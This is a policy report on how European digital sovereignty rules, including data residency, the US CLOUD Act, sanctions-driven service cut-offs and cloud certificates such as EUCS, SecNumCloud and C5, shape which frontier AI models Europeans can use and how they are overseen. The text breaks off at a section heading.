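# How European digital sovereignty policy shapes access to frontier AI models and their oversight

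## What European digital sovereignty policy is and how it touches AI models

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the European Union (EU), to run its digital systems and data as it chooses, without another state being able to read, disrupt or withdraw them. European governments have made it a policy goal because American companies supply most of the cloud computing Europeans rent and the strongest AI models they use. The main instruments are data-residency rules (which keep data inside a territory), security certificates for cloud services, purchasing rules for public bodies, and public support for European models. Apart from the support for models, these instruments mostly govern clouds and data. They also affect AI, because a large model must run on someone's computers and process whatever its user sends. A rule about where health records may go, for example, in practice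 also limits which models may summarise them. The stakes are highest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and for their oversight through testing, monitoring and enforcement.

Cloud market share is one measure of this dependence. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at around 15% since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70% of it. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each. A European Parliament study cited in Stroebele Romero's *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026) puts the European share a little lower, at 13%. The European Commission, the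 EU's executive, wants 30% by 2035, but the most optimistic scenario in its own impact assessment reaches only 17%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. These figures cover cloud services in general, and the European share of AI use could be quite different.

People use the word "sovereignty" for several things, and a policy can advance some of them without advancing others. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a literature review, finds the term applied to state authority, the autonomy of domestic industry, personal self-determination and collective control over data. A ministry that moves its files from an American cloud to a French one gives the state more control and brings business to a French company, but the citizens whose data is in those files may have no more say over it than before.

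The motive has also changed. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) collects 22 announcements from 2005 to 2025 of European public bodies moving away from dominant software. Before 2020, these bodies mostly cited cost and the difficulty of leaving a supplier. Afterwards, they increasingly cited sovereignty and geopolitical risk. Sarkar picked publicised cases, so the collection is better evidence of the reasons officials give than of how often public bodies switch.

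### The two fears

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a bill that would grade cloud services by sovereignty. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission worries that foreign law can compel a provider to hand over European data and that "unilateral decisions by third-country [non-EU] actors could disrupt service provision".

Europeans who worry about US access to their data usually have in mind the US CLOUD Act of 2018. Under section 2713 of the United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a provider of communication or remote computing services must meet its disclosure duties for any customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is stored inside or outside the United States. An American company that controls a disk in Frankfurt must therefore produce its contents if a US authority has a valid warrant. heise online's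 *Not sovereign* reported that Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France, told the French Senate he could not guarantee that data from a French public purchasing body would never go to the US government. This was not an admission that such a transfer had happened.

American officials regard this as much less dramatic. The U.S. Department of Justice's white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) says the Act is meant to speed up access to evidence that foreign partners need for investigations of serious crime. When the department announced the paper, it argued that the disclosure rule only restored the practice from before 2016, when an appeals court sided with Microsoft over emails stored in Ireland. On this account, the Act gave investigators no new authority to acquire data and brought no new companies under US jurisdiction, and an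 international convention on cybercrime already requires its members to have the same power over providers in their territory. According to NYU's *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act*, a department official added that many European countries impose the same duty on their own providers.

Both sides can be right, because a foreign state can hold this power over European files even if the power is old, common and subject to a judge. Encryption with a key that only the customer holds protects stored files well, but it works less well for AI, since a model ordinarily has to process the prompt in readable form.

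The fear of a cut-off became mainstream more recently. The best-documented European case is Amsterdam Trade Bank, which did not involve AI. The bank was Dutch-licensed, with some 23,000 private account holders and a Russian parent, Alfa-Bank. After the invasion of Ukraine, Britain sanctioned the parent on 24 March 2022, and the United States sanctioned both parent and subsidiary on 6 April. DNB's *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank to the finance minister, reports that British and American suppliers then ended their services or were about to. Software licensors, mainly American, announced that on 6 May they would terminate licences the bank needed to operate, and the bank saw no replacement that was both able and willing to step in quickly. It filed for bankruptcy on 22 April.

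Microsoft had already shut the bank's staff out of their email, and Amazon had given notice that it would withdraw cloud storage, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. The bankruptcy trustees had to go to court to get access to the mailboxes, and the judge threatened Microsoft with fines of €10 million a day, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. Several large banks were also refusing to process payments, so nobody can say whether the loss of IT alone would have made the bank fail. But it lost its suppliers even though it was solvent and held a European licence.

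Politicians more often cite a case whose facts are less clear. In May 2025 PBS carried an Associated Press report that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom the US government had sanctioned. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended services to the court itself. At a British House of Commons hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), Hugh Milward of Microsoft went further and said the court had made the decision. The company later asked Parliament to correct an "inaccuracy" in that evidence, according to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Whoever disabled the account, Khan lost his email in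 the Netherlands because of a US sanction.

Europe can also cause a company to lose digital services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it, and restored them days later. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, uses the episode to argue that several governments have this power, and notes that suspensions of core digital services have so far been rare and narrow. That is a fair reason to think a continent-wide shutdown unlikely, but it is less reassuring to a ministry that has to plan for one anyway. The problem reached AI models in June 2026, when a US directive took two of Anthropic's models off the market for some weeks.

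### The layers of an AI deployment

Whether an AI system that summarises a ministry's case files is "sovereign" depends on who controls each of six layers, and one party seldom controls them all.

The **chips** are almost certainly foreign. The EU depends on other countries both to design and to fabricate advanced chips, as Raconteur notes. The **data centre**, meaning the building and its power supply, may well be in Europe, but it often has an American owner. Synergy Research Group estimates that US cloud companies invest some €10 billion in European facilities every quarter.

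The **cloud operator** runs the machines, holds the administrator accounts and installs updates. It usually also owns the data centre, though in some sovereign clouds (services organised to limit the power of foreign states and parent companies) one company operates the cloud using another's technology. In one case, SAP undertook to keep Microsoft's services running for government customers of its Delos Cloud even under foreign sanctions, which would mean SAP running software that Microsoft writes, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

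The **model weights** are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so most developers of frontier models keep their weights secret or share them only with selected cloud companies. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs for download. More than one party controls the **safeguards**. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the weights, but someone who has them can undo it with further training. Whoever runs the service controls the filters on prompts and answers and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. The ministry has the legal right to decide what happens to the **user data**, but the operator of the machines can usually access it while the model is working.

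Tran points out that a model on domestic servers may still depend on foreign chips, software tools or updates. Foreign dependencies can cause harm at very different speeds. A ministry's work stops the same day if its cloud account is closed, whereas a ban on chip exports does harm only when the installed chips need replacing. A ministry worried about the CLOUD Act should look first at the operator, since the chips' origin hardly matters to that risk.

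### Three ways to use a model

Users get the layers bundled together. A ministry can use the developer's app or programming interface, use a copy hosted by a cloud company, or download open weights and run them itself. Contracts vary, but power is usually distributed as follows.

| Way of using the model | Who can see the data | Who can cut it off | Who can monitor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, and potentially any cloud company whose machines it rents | The developer, its cloud supplier, or a state with power over either | The developer |
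| Copy that a cloud company hosts | The cloud company; the developer only where the contract allows | The cloud company, the developer by ending the licence, or a state with power over either | The cloud company, sometimes together with the developer |
| Downloaded weights on the user's own machines | The user | Nobody at a distance | The user |

A customer using a hosted copy may be able to choose in-region inference, which means the model runs and processes prompts and answers on computers inside a given territory. Fewer services are available in-region than in the full catalogue. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft's cloud offered around 10,000 AI services, of which about 1,800 were available from within the UK. Those figures cover services of every sort, many of them niche, so it is unclear from them whether the unavailable services include any that a ministry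 would want.

The last row of the table holds in full only if "locally" means on the user's own hardware, and even then the developer can withhold the next version. Many organisations run open weights on rented cloud machines instead. The cloud company can then close the account and may be able to access the data, much as with a hosted copy, though the user can take the weights elsewhere.

Each protection in the table makes oversight harder. Someone has to monitor how people use a model to notice that a user is planning a cyberattack with it, so an arrangement that hides prompts from the developer also hides misuse. The developer also cannot recall weights that no foreign government can withdraw, even if somebody discovers a dangerous flaw a year later.

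### From a rule to weaker oversight

The AI safety case against sovereignty policy is that it could make Europe more independent but leave it with worse and less supervised models. Four things have to be true in turn for that to happen.

1. A European rule narrows the choice of host. If American cloud companies can satisfy the rule with a European data centre or a local partner, the effect stops here.
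2. The narrower choice of host narrows the choice of model. This depends on which developers let which hosts run their weights.
3. The models that remain are weaker or less tested. These need separate evidence, since a developer can test a mediocre model thoroughly and a strong one badly.
4. Oversight suffers. A weaker model may simply be less dangerous, and a ministry that gets clumsier summaries has lost quality without necessarily losing any safety.

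If a European office uses a weak model, European policy is not necessarily the cause. The US government may have restricted exports, or the developer may have decided not to release its best model in Europe, or at all. The buyer may also have preferred the weaker model. Sarkar read over 700 comments on an online forum, mostly from software developers and business owners, and found people willing to accept less functional software to buy European. Those comments were about software in general, but the same preference could easily extend to AI. Measuring the effect of a European rule therefore requires comparing the model a user has with the one the same user would have had without the rule.

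European frontier models would break the chain. The Commission meant to encourage them for a time, but now seems less committed to doing so. According to Stroebele Romero, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in September 2026 that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, and she emphasized AI in industry.

Local control may instead improve oversight. A public body that runs its own copy of a model can keep complete logs and test the exact version its staff use, which a remote supplier might change without much warning. It can also admit outside auditors without asking a US company. A European regulator can more easily inspect and fine a provider whose staff and servers are within its reach. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on having people who can do the work. Tran asks whether a ministry can evaluate a system independently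 of its supplier, and observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

Both hypotheses could be true, because "oversight" covers more than one task. A hospital that runs its own model could get better at catching the model's mistakes about patients, while the developer loses its only chance to notice someone there using the model to write malware.

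## Data-residency rules and which models can be used from European data centres

EU data-protection law does not generally require personal data to stay in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions for transfers out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. For example, a hospital in Lyon that sends a patient's letter to a model in Virginia needs a legal ground for the transfer.

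The simplest legal ground for sending personal data outside the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects such data about as well as the EU does. Data can then flow there without further formalities. Without an adequacy decision, exporters mostly use standard contractual clauses, Commission-written terms that bind the recipient to European standards. The GDPR also has exceptions, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned, but regulators read them too narrowly for a hospital to rely on them every day.

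### Schrems II and the Data Privacy Framework

The United States has had three adequacy arrangements, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two. It struck down the second, Privacy Shield, in July 2020 in the judgment known as Schrems II, after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. The court found that US surveillance law let intelligence agencies collect more of Europeans' data than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this in court.

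The judges upheld the standard clauses but made them harder to use. An exporter now has to check whether the destination country's law would override the contract's protections, since a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency. If so, the exporter has to add protections or stop the transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, later accepted encryption for stored files if the keys stayed in Europe. It could not think of any technical measure that would work where foreign authorities have excessive powers and the cloud company needs to read the data, as it normally does to run a language model.

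The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, eased the problem. In October 2022, President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and created a court to review complaints. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in July 2023. The decision covers only American companies that certify their compliance, but the order's limits on surveillance also protect data sent under standard clauses.

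Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, so it did not consider that President Trump had dismissed the Democratic members of a US privacy oversight board in January 2025, leaving the board without a quorum. A president can also revoke an executive order. A buyer planning a five-year contract therefore has reason to keep data in Europe, even though the law currently allows transfers to certified American companies.

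### Where data really has to stay

Some laws require data to stay within a particular territory, but they are narrow. German law allows cloud processing of health and social-insurance data only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a few countries with equivalent status, or in a country with an adequacy decision, and the processor must have an establishment in Germany. France's certification standard for hosts of health data has required storage in the EEA since its 2024 revision. German tax law lets companies keep electronic accounts elsewhere in the EU but requires permission to move them outside it. A 2018 EU regulation forbids member states from imposing localisation rules on non-personal data unless public security justifies them.

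Even the German health rule can allow US processing while the framework lasts, because it accepts countries with an adequacy decision. If the framework fell, the rule would become much stricter without any change to its text.

Elsewhere, the demand for European hosting usually comes from buyers. EU financial rules, for instance, require a bank's contracts to state where a technology supplier will process data, but they do not require the processing to happen in Europe. Banks and ministries often add that requirement themselves, because European hosting spares them an assessment of American surveillance law and is easier to explain to a data-protection officer or a works council. Buyers can waive their own requirement, unlike a statutory one, when a much better model is available only abroad.

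### The path of a prompt

Suppose a caseworker at a French agency uploads a PDF of a letter to have it summarized. The agency has bought European residency from OpenAI, which defines "Europe" as the EEA plus Switzerland. The guarantees depend on whether the agency uses OpenAI's programming interface (API) or the business version of ChatGPT. The table combines the API documentation of November 2026 with OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, as it stood in August.

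| Stage | What happens | Can data leave Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Login and routing | The request reaches OpenAI. For the API, Cloudflare, an American network company, decrypts it inside the region | Yes: account data and metadata in both products. ChatGPT may also handle login and routing elsewhere |
| Reading the file | Software extracts the text of the letter | Yes, in ChatGPT |
| Running the model | Graphics processors (GPUs) produce the summary | No |
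| Using tools | A web search or connected app receives part of the request | Yes, on the outside company's terms |
| Logging | OpenAI records usage data and, depending on the contract, some content | Yes, for usage data |
| Human support | Staff deal with the agency's support request | Yes |
| Storage and deletion | Cached data expires within 24 hours. Other content may remain for 30 days or until the customer deletes it | No, for the content that residency covers |

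The second row matters most for this caseworker. ChatGPT's guarantee covers work on GPUs, but text extraction from PDF and Word files runs on ordinary processors, which may be outside Europe. The whole letter could therefore leave Europe before a European GPU starts to summarise it. Pasting the text into the chat would avoid the extraction step.

OpenAI may process system data from its API anywhere. This includes support requests and the descriptions developers write to make the model answer in a fixed format. If a hospital's format has a field called "HIV status", the field's name could leave Europe, although the patient's answer would not. The European Data Protection Board counts remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer, so a file stored in Frankfurt is transferred when a supplier's support engineer opens it in California.

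An agency that buys data residency therefore still needs a legal ground for some transfers, at least those of its staff's account details, but much less of its sensitive data leaves Europe.

### What developers offer in Europe

OpenAI began storing customer data in Europe in February 2025, but that November its "inference residency", which keeps the processing of prompts in a chosen region, was available only in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. By late August 2026 OpenAI offered it in Europe to eligible ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers at no extra cost. API customers pay 10% more for models released since March 2026. They also have to go through the sales team and get approval for reduced retention of their prompts, which makes European processing harder for a small charity to obtain than for a ministry.

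API customers with European residency can use strong models. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI's list of eligible models included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Changelog* had described as the company's most capable model when it was released in September. The list did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI had released six days earlier (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), but it may have been out of date. GPT-6.1 Sol already had European residency for its fastest mode nine days after its release, so any real delay for GPT-6.2 could also be short.

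Anthropic's own API gives customers much less choice of location. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, in November 2026 customers could choose to have data processed only in the United States or anywhere in the world, but could store it only in the United States. The company's marketing page, *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, advertises regional residency and inference, but customers who want European processing have to use Claude through one of the large cloud providers.

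Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts Anthropic's models on a service called Bedrock, which can keep a request in one cloud region, move it between regions within a geography such as the EU, or send it anywhere in the world. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends routing within a geography for customers with data-residency obligations. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* listed this option for European regions in July 2026. For the stronger Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* still listed only worldwide routing from all eight of its European regions on 11 November. By then Anthropic had announced a successor, Fable 5.2.

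Cloud companies' announcements about where a model is available are easy to misread. When AWS launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it named Stockholm as one of two regions where the model was available. With worldwide routing, the named region is only where a request enters the network, so a customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5.1 through Stockholm has no guarantee that the model will process it in Sweden, or even in Europe.

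| Model and supplier | Release date | Can inference stay in Europe? (date checked) | Extra price or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 3 September 2026 | Yes (23 November) | 10% more; no Fast or Ultrafast mode |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI API | 29 September 2026 | Yes (23 November) | 10% more |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI API | 17 November 2026 | Not listed (23 November) | |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI | Varies by model | Yes, for GPU work (31 August) | No surcharge; no beta features, Codex Web or third-party GPTs |
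| GPT-6 Astra, AWS | 8 September 2026 | No (10 September) | |
| Claude models, Anthropic API | Varies by model | No (23 November) | Storage in the US only |
| Claude Opus 5, AWS | By July 2026 | Yes (31 July) | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AWS | 1 September 2026 | No (11 November) | Customer must accept AWS review of its data |

The same model can be available in Europe from one supplier and not from another. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* listed only worldwide routing from Europe two days after the model arrived there, though AWS may have added a European option since. Microsoft may process a request at any of its sites within the EU "data zone" on its Azure cloud, but customers have to check whether the zone includes each model.

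When Google launched a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on its cloud in November 2025, it provided only a worldwide endpoint, although customers could run the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in European regions. Mistral, the French developer, hosts its API in the EU by default, but customers can choose its American service. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, so other European hosts can offer them.

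### Does residency push users to weaker models?

In October 2026, an organisation that bought directly from OpenAI could run GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best generally available model at the time, on European GPUs for a 10% surcharge. This option was slower and lacked a few functions, which could matter to a software company but would matter little to a ministry that summarises letters.

An organisation tied to AWS and Claude that insisted on European processing had to use Opus 5 or another older model for at least ten weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. It could have switched to OpenAI, but a public body with a framework contract and software built around one supplier cannot easily switch every time the model rankings change.

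A third case arises in the weeks after a release, when the new model may not yet be eligible for European residency. If OpenAI's list was accurate on 23 November, a customer with European residency was paying $11 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a customer without residency paid $8 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The European customer would have paid over a third more per token for the older model. On OpenAI's figures, the newer model also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. This is a real loss for the European customer, but it would last only until OpenAI made the new model eligible.

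The evidence does not suggest that European law caused these gaps. AWS also offered only worldwide routing for Fable 5.1 from Tokyo, Sydney and São Paulo, so Europeans faced the same limit as most of the world outside North America. OpenAI gives Europe better residency options than most other places. Its API customers in Britain, Canada and Japan can store data locally but get no promise of local processing. In the United Arab Emirates, ChatGPT customers who wanted local inference in August 2026 could use only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Europe's large market and its buyers' insistence on residency may have helped it get newer models, though OpenAI doesn't give its reasons.

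A buyer that wants the newest model can also relax its own data-residency rule. Worldwide routing is legally awkward, because the Data Privacy Framework covers only the United States and a request might go to a country without an adequacy decision. Processing only in the United States is simpler if the supplier has certified under the framework. Anthropic offers this option, but a European customer would pay 10% more for it.

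Data residency can affect oversight even when it doesn't change which models customers can use. By default, OpenAI may keep API prompts and answers in logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers who want European residency have to adopt one of four alternative arrangements, and the two standard ones keep nearly all their content out of those logs. Anthropic, by contrast, classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which means extra data retention and safety review wherever a customer uses it, according to AWS (2026). AWS and Anthropic have built a system meant to let eligible customers accept those checks while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control.

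### Why an American parent still has duties

An American company that stores data in Europe must still comply with the CLOUD Act, which applies wherever the data is stored. The company also remains subject to the foreign-intelligence law at issue in Schrems II, which lets US agencies direct American providers to hand over foreigners' communications.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still have another lawful ground for the transfer. Without one, an American supplier could face a US court's penalties if it refuses and a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies. The customer cannot resolve that conflict and may not learn of the order.

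In October 2020, a judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, considered a request from campaigners to suspend the Health Data Hub, a national medical research database that Microsoft was hosting in the Netherlands. The judge accepted that US authorities might demand the data despite its location. He let the project continue because the danger was hypothetical and researchers needed the data during the pandemic, but he asked for further precautions.

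Customers can reduce the risk by limiting how much data the provider stores. Under OpenAI's "zero data retention" terms, for example, the company stores very little content that an authority could later demand. OpenAI also lets customers encrypt stored data with their own keys, but this gives limited protection because they have to keep the keys in the key-management service of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or copy them there.

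## Cloud security certificates and sovereign clouds

An American cloud company remains subject to American law even when its data centre is in Europe, so some governments have tried to make independence from foreign law a condition of a security certificate. To certify a cloud service, an outside auditor checks it against a list of requirements, such as how the provider encrypts files, who holds administrator accounts and how quickly staff repair known flaws. Customers can seldom check these things themselves. Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025) point out in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* that customers who cannot recognise a secure service will not pay extra for one, so providers have less reason to invest in security.

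The long dispute has been over whether the auditor should also check who owns the cloud provider. An ownership rule can affect which models people can use even if it doesn't mention AI. Suppose only European-controlled hosts can get the certificate. A ministry that needs a certified cloud could then use GPT or Gemini there only if OpenAI or Google let one of those hosts run the model.

### How EUCS stalled

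On 9 December 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), which would replace various national certificates with a single one. ENISA's first draft, a year later, had three levels (basic, substantial and high). It explicitly set no restrictions on where providers kept data or which law applied to them, and only required them to disclose both.

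France had a particular reason to want ownership rules in the EUCS. Its national qualification, SecNumCloud, has excluded providers under non-European control since 2022, and an EUCS without such rules could have ended that exclusion. Under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, a national scheme lapses once an EU scheme covers the same services, although existing certificates remain valid until they expire and a state can exceptionally keep its own scheme for reasons of national cybersecurity.

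ENISA's draft of May 2023 came close to the French position. It split the "high" level into two grades. At the lower grade, a provider had to assess the risk that foreign law posed to its customers' data and offer at least one option in which everything stayed in the EU. The upper grade, for the most sensitive data, such as government deliberations, medical records and trade secrets, required a provider to have its global headquarters in the EU and be free from effective control by any non-EU company. The provider also had to store and process all customer data in the EU and install technical safeguards to ensure it would not comply with a foreign investigator's request.

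Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not meet the headquarters rule by building data centres in Europe. According to Agence Europe's *France appeals to Legal Service of Council of EU*, foreign suppliers' remaining option was a joint venture or other cooperation with a European company.

EUCS certification was meant to be voluntary, but it could have become a condition for selling cloud services to much of the economy. The NIS 2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, lets governments require hospitals, banks and energy companies to use certified services, and public buyers can take certificates into account in tenders.

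Italy and Spain supported France, as did Germany for a time. The Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and several other countries objected that the rules would shut out good suppliers and amount to protectionism. Businesses were also divided. In April 2024, 18 European companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, asked to keep the ownership rules. In June, 26 industry groups, some of which represented financial firms, asked for a label that did not discriminate against American providers.

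By then ENISA had removed the rules on location and ownership. Its March 2024 draft dropped the annex that contained them and went back to a single "high" level. The draft still required contracts to be under the law of a member state, with European courts deciding disputes. That protects a customer in a contract dispute, but it does not stop an American court from ordering the provider's parent company to produce data.

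Both sides also had legal arguments. France asked the lawyers of the Council, which represents the member states, to check the new version. But Eckhardt and Hoffmann concluded that sovereignty requirements in EUCS would themselves be legally problematic. Their analysis covers the limits of the Cybersecurity Act, the powers of member states and the EU's obligations under trade law.

EUCS then came off the agenda of a meeting on 18 June 2024. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain* reported that France was fighting to keep SecNumCloud, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines on how states could apply the scheme nationally, particularly on sovereignty. The procedure makes deadlock easy because the Commission cannot adopt a scheme before a committee of member states has given its opinion, and the scheme fails if both that committee and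 an appeal committee reject it. Parliament has no vote on schemes, but its industry committee voted in October 2023 for a larger role in certification, according to Agence Europe's *Cybersecurity—MEPs agree to give European Parliament more power over European certification schemes*.

### A new Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to end the dispute by treating technical and "non-technical" risks separately. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace the Cybersecurity Act, would limit certificates to technical risks. Another part of the law would deal with non-technical risks in supply chains, which the law firm CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* describes as risks from dependence and influence rather than from flaws in code or hardware alone. The Commission expects that part, together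 with the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and its four grades of sovereignty, to fill the gap that EUCS would leave. Work on EUCS could then resume.

Industry groups had asked for different things. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wants voluntary certificates with purely technical criteria, and cites EUCS as an example of an opaque process. Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, from an association of digital-security companies, argues that the revised law should allow a "High+" level. The Commission's text is much closer to Bitkom's position. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), another industry paper, welcomes the supply-chain rules but warns that they could lead to far-reaching measures without a predictable procedure.

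A government might still try to reintroduce ownership requirements through "extension profiles", which would let a scheme add requirements for particular uses, including extra security measures that a member state has imposed under NIS 2. Its chances would depend on how strictly the final law limits certificates to technical risks.

The proposal would also normally give ENISA one year to develop a scheme. EUCS has taken seven years, and a final draft is still pending, according to Cullen International.

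The new Act was still under negotiation in early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, shows that governments generally welcomed the certification rules but questioned some deadlines and wanted a larger role. They had more doubts about the supply-chain part. When ministers debated it in June, France wanted states to assess "technical and non-technical risks" jointly, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. In August, Markéta Gregorová, Parliament's lead negotiator, named stronger certification among her priorities in an interview with Tar (2026), *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*.

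In late November the member states reportedly gave up the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. They feared Chinese trade retaliation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), which cites Politico. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) adds that regulators will look at individual companies instead and keep the power to ban dangerous equipment.

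This matters little for American clouds, since China was widely seen as the target. But it confirms that the new Act is unlikely to include rules on American ownership, which leaves them to CADA and national schemes such as SecNumCloud.

### SecNumCloud and C5

France and Germany have the two best-known national standards, and they treat foreign providers very differently. For France's SecNumCloud, an approved evaluator audits the service, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, then decides whether to qualify it. Germany's C5, a catalogue of criteria from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), works more like a financial audit. The provider hires an auditor, who writes a report for customers that includes any deviations from the criteria. A "type 1" report covers whether the provider has designed suitable controls, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over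 a period of months.

| | SecNumCloud 3.2 | C5 | EUCS, top grade of the 2023 draft | EUCS, "high" level of the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | EU | Anywhere | EU | Anywhere |
| Non-EU ownership | At most 24% for one shareholder and 39% for all together | No limit | No effective control | No limit |
| Location of data | EU | Provider discloses it | EU | Provider discloses it |
| Staff | Administration from the EU; supervised exceptions for support | Vetting, but no rule on residence | Administration from the EU; narrow exceptions for support | No requirement to work from the EU |
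| Protection against foreign orders | Non-EU suppliers must have no technical means of reaching customer data | Provider checks that a request is lawful and informs the customer if it may | Technical safeguards against complying | Contracts under EU law |

Under SecNumCloud, ANSSI lets an American company own a limited share of a qualified provider but not control it. The company can also supply the software, as long as the provider can operate the service independently and the company cannot access the data.

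C5 excludes almost no providers because of their nationality. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have C5 reports for their ordinary clouds. German law requires C5 for health data in the cloud, and a hospital can meet that requirement with an American provider. An AI developer that sells through Amazon can therefore reach customers that require C5 without changing anything, but to reach those that require SecNumCloud, it has to trust a European-controlled company with its weights.

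### What the American companies offer

American cloud companies have responded partly by licensing their technology to European operators and partly by building more isolated services of their own.

Two French companies, Bleu and S3NS, run American cloud technology under licence. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's Azure cloud and office software from French data centres. S3NS, a Thales company in which Google has a small stake, runs Google's cloud technology and inspects Google's updates before installing them. ANSSI qualified S3NS's main service in December 2025. Bleu was still seeking qualification then and hoped to complete the process in the first half of 2026.

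Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, does much the same with Microsoft technology for the German public sector. Germany has no equivalent of SecNumCloud, so Delos follows security requirements that the federal government and BSI set for the project.

In January 2026 AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, as part of a planned €7.8 billion investment. It is separate from Amazon's other regions, with its own accounts, billing and German operating companies. EU residents run it, and AWS intends to move to a staff of EU citizens. Because Amazon owns all of it, it cannot qualify for SecNumCloud.

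Microsoft offers two services besides its partners' clouds. Its Sovereign Public Cloud adds controls to its ordinary European cloud regions, such as requiring staff who live in Europe to approve and supervise remote access by engineers elsewhere. Its Sovereign Private Cloud runs Microsoft software on machines that the customer or a partner controls, and it can work without a connection to Microsoft.

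| Offer | Owner | Operator | Certificate | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu, with Microsoft technology | SecNumCloud in progress (end of 2025) | Depends on which Azure AI services Microsoft and Bleu bring across |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as a minority shareholder | S3NS, with Google technology | SecNumCloud (December 2025) | Began with general computing and data services; Google's AI services to follow |
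| Delos | SAP | Delos and partners, with Microsoft technology | German federal requirements | OpenAI models planned for 2026 |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's German companies | C5 (2026) | A selection on Bedrock |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | C5 | Models in Microsoft's ordinary European regions |
| Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud | Customer or partner owns the machines | Customer or partner | Depends on the operator | Large models that run offline (announced February 2026) |

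### How far their models trail

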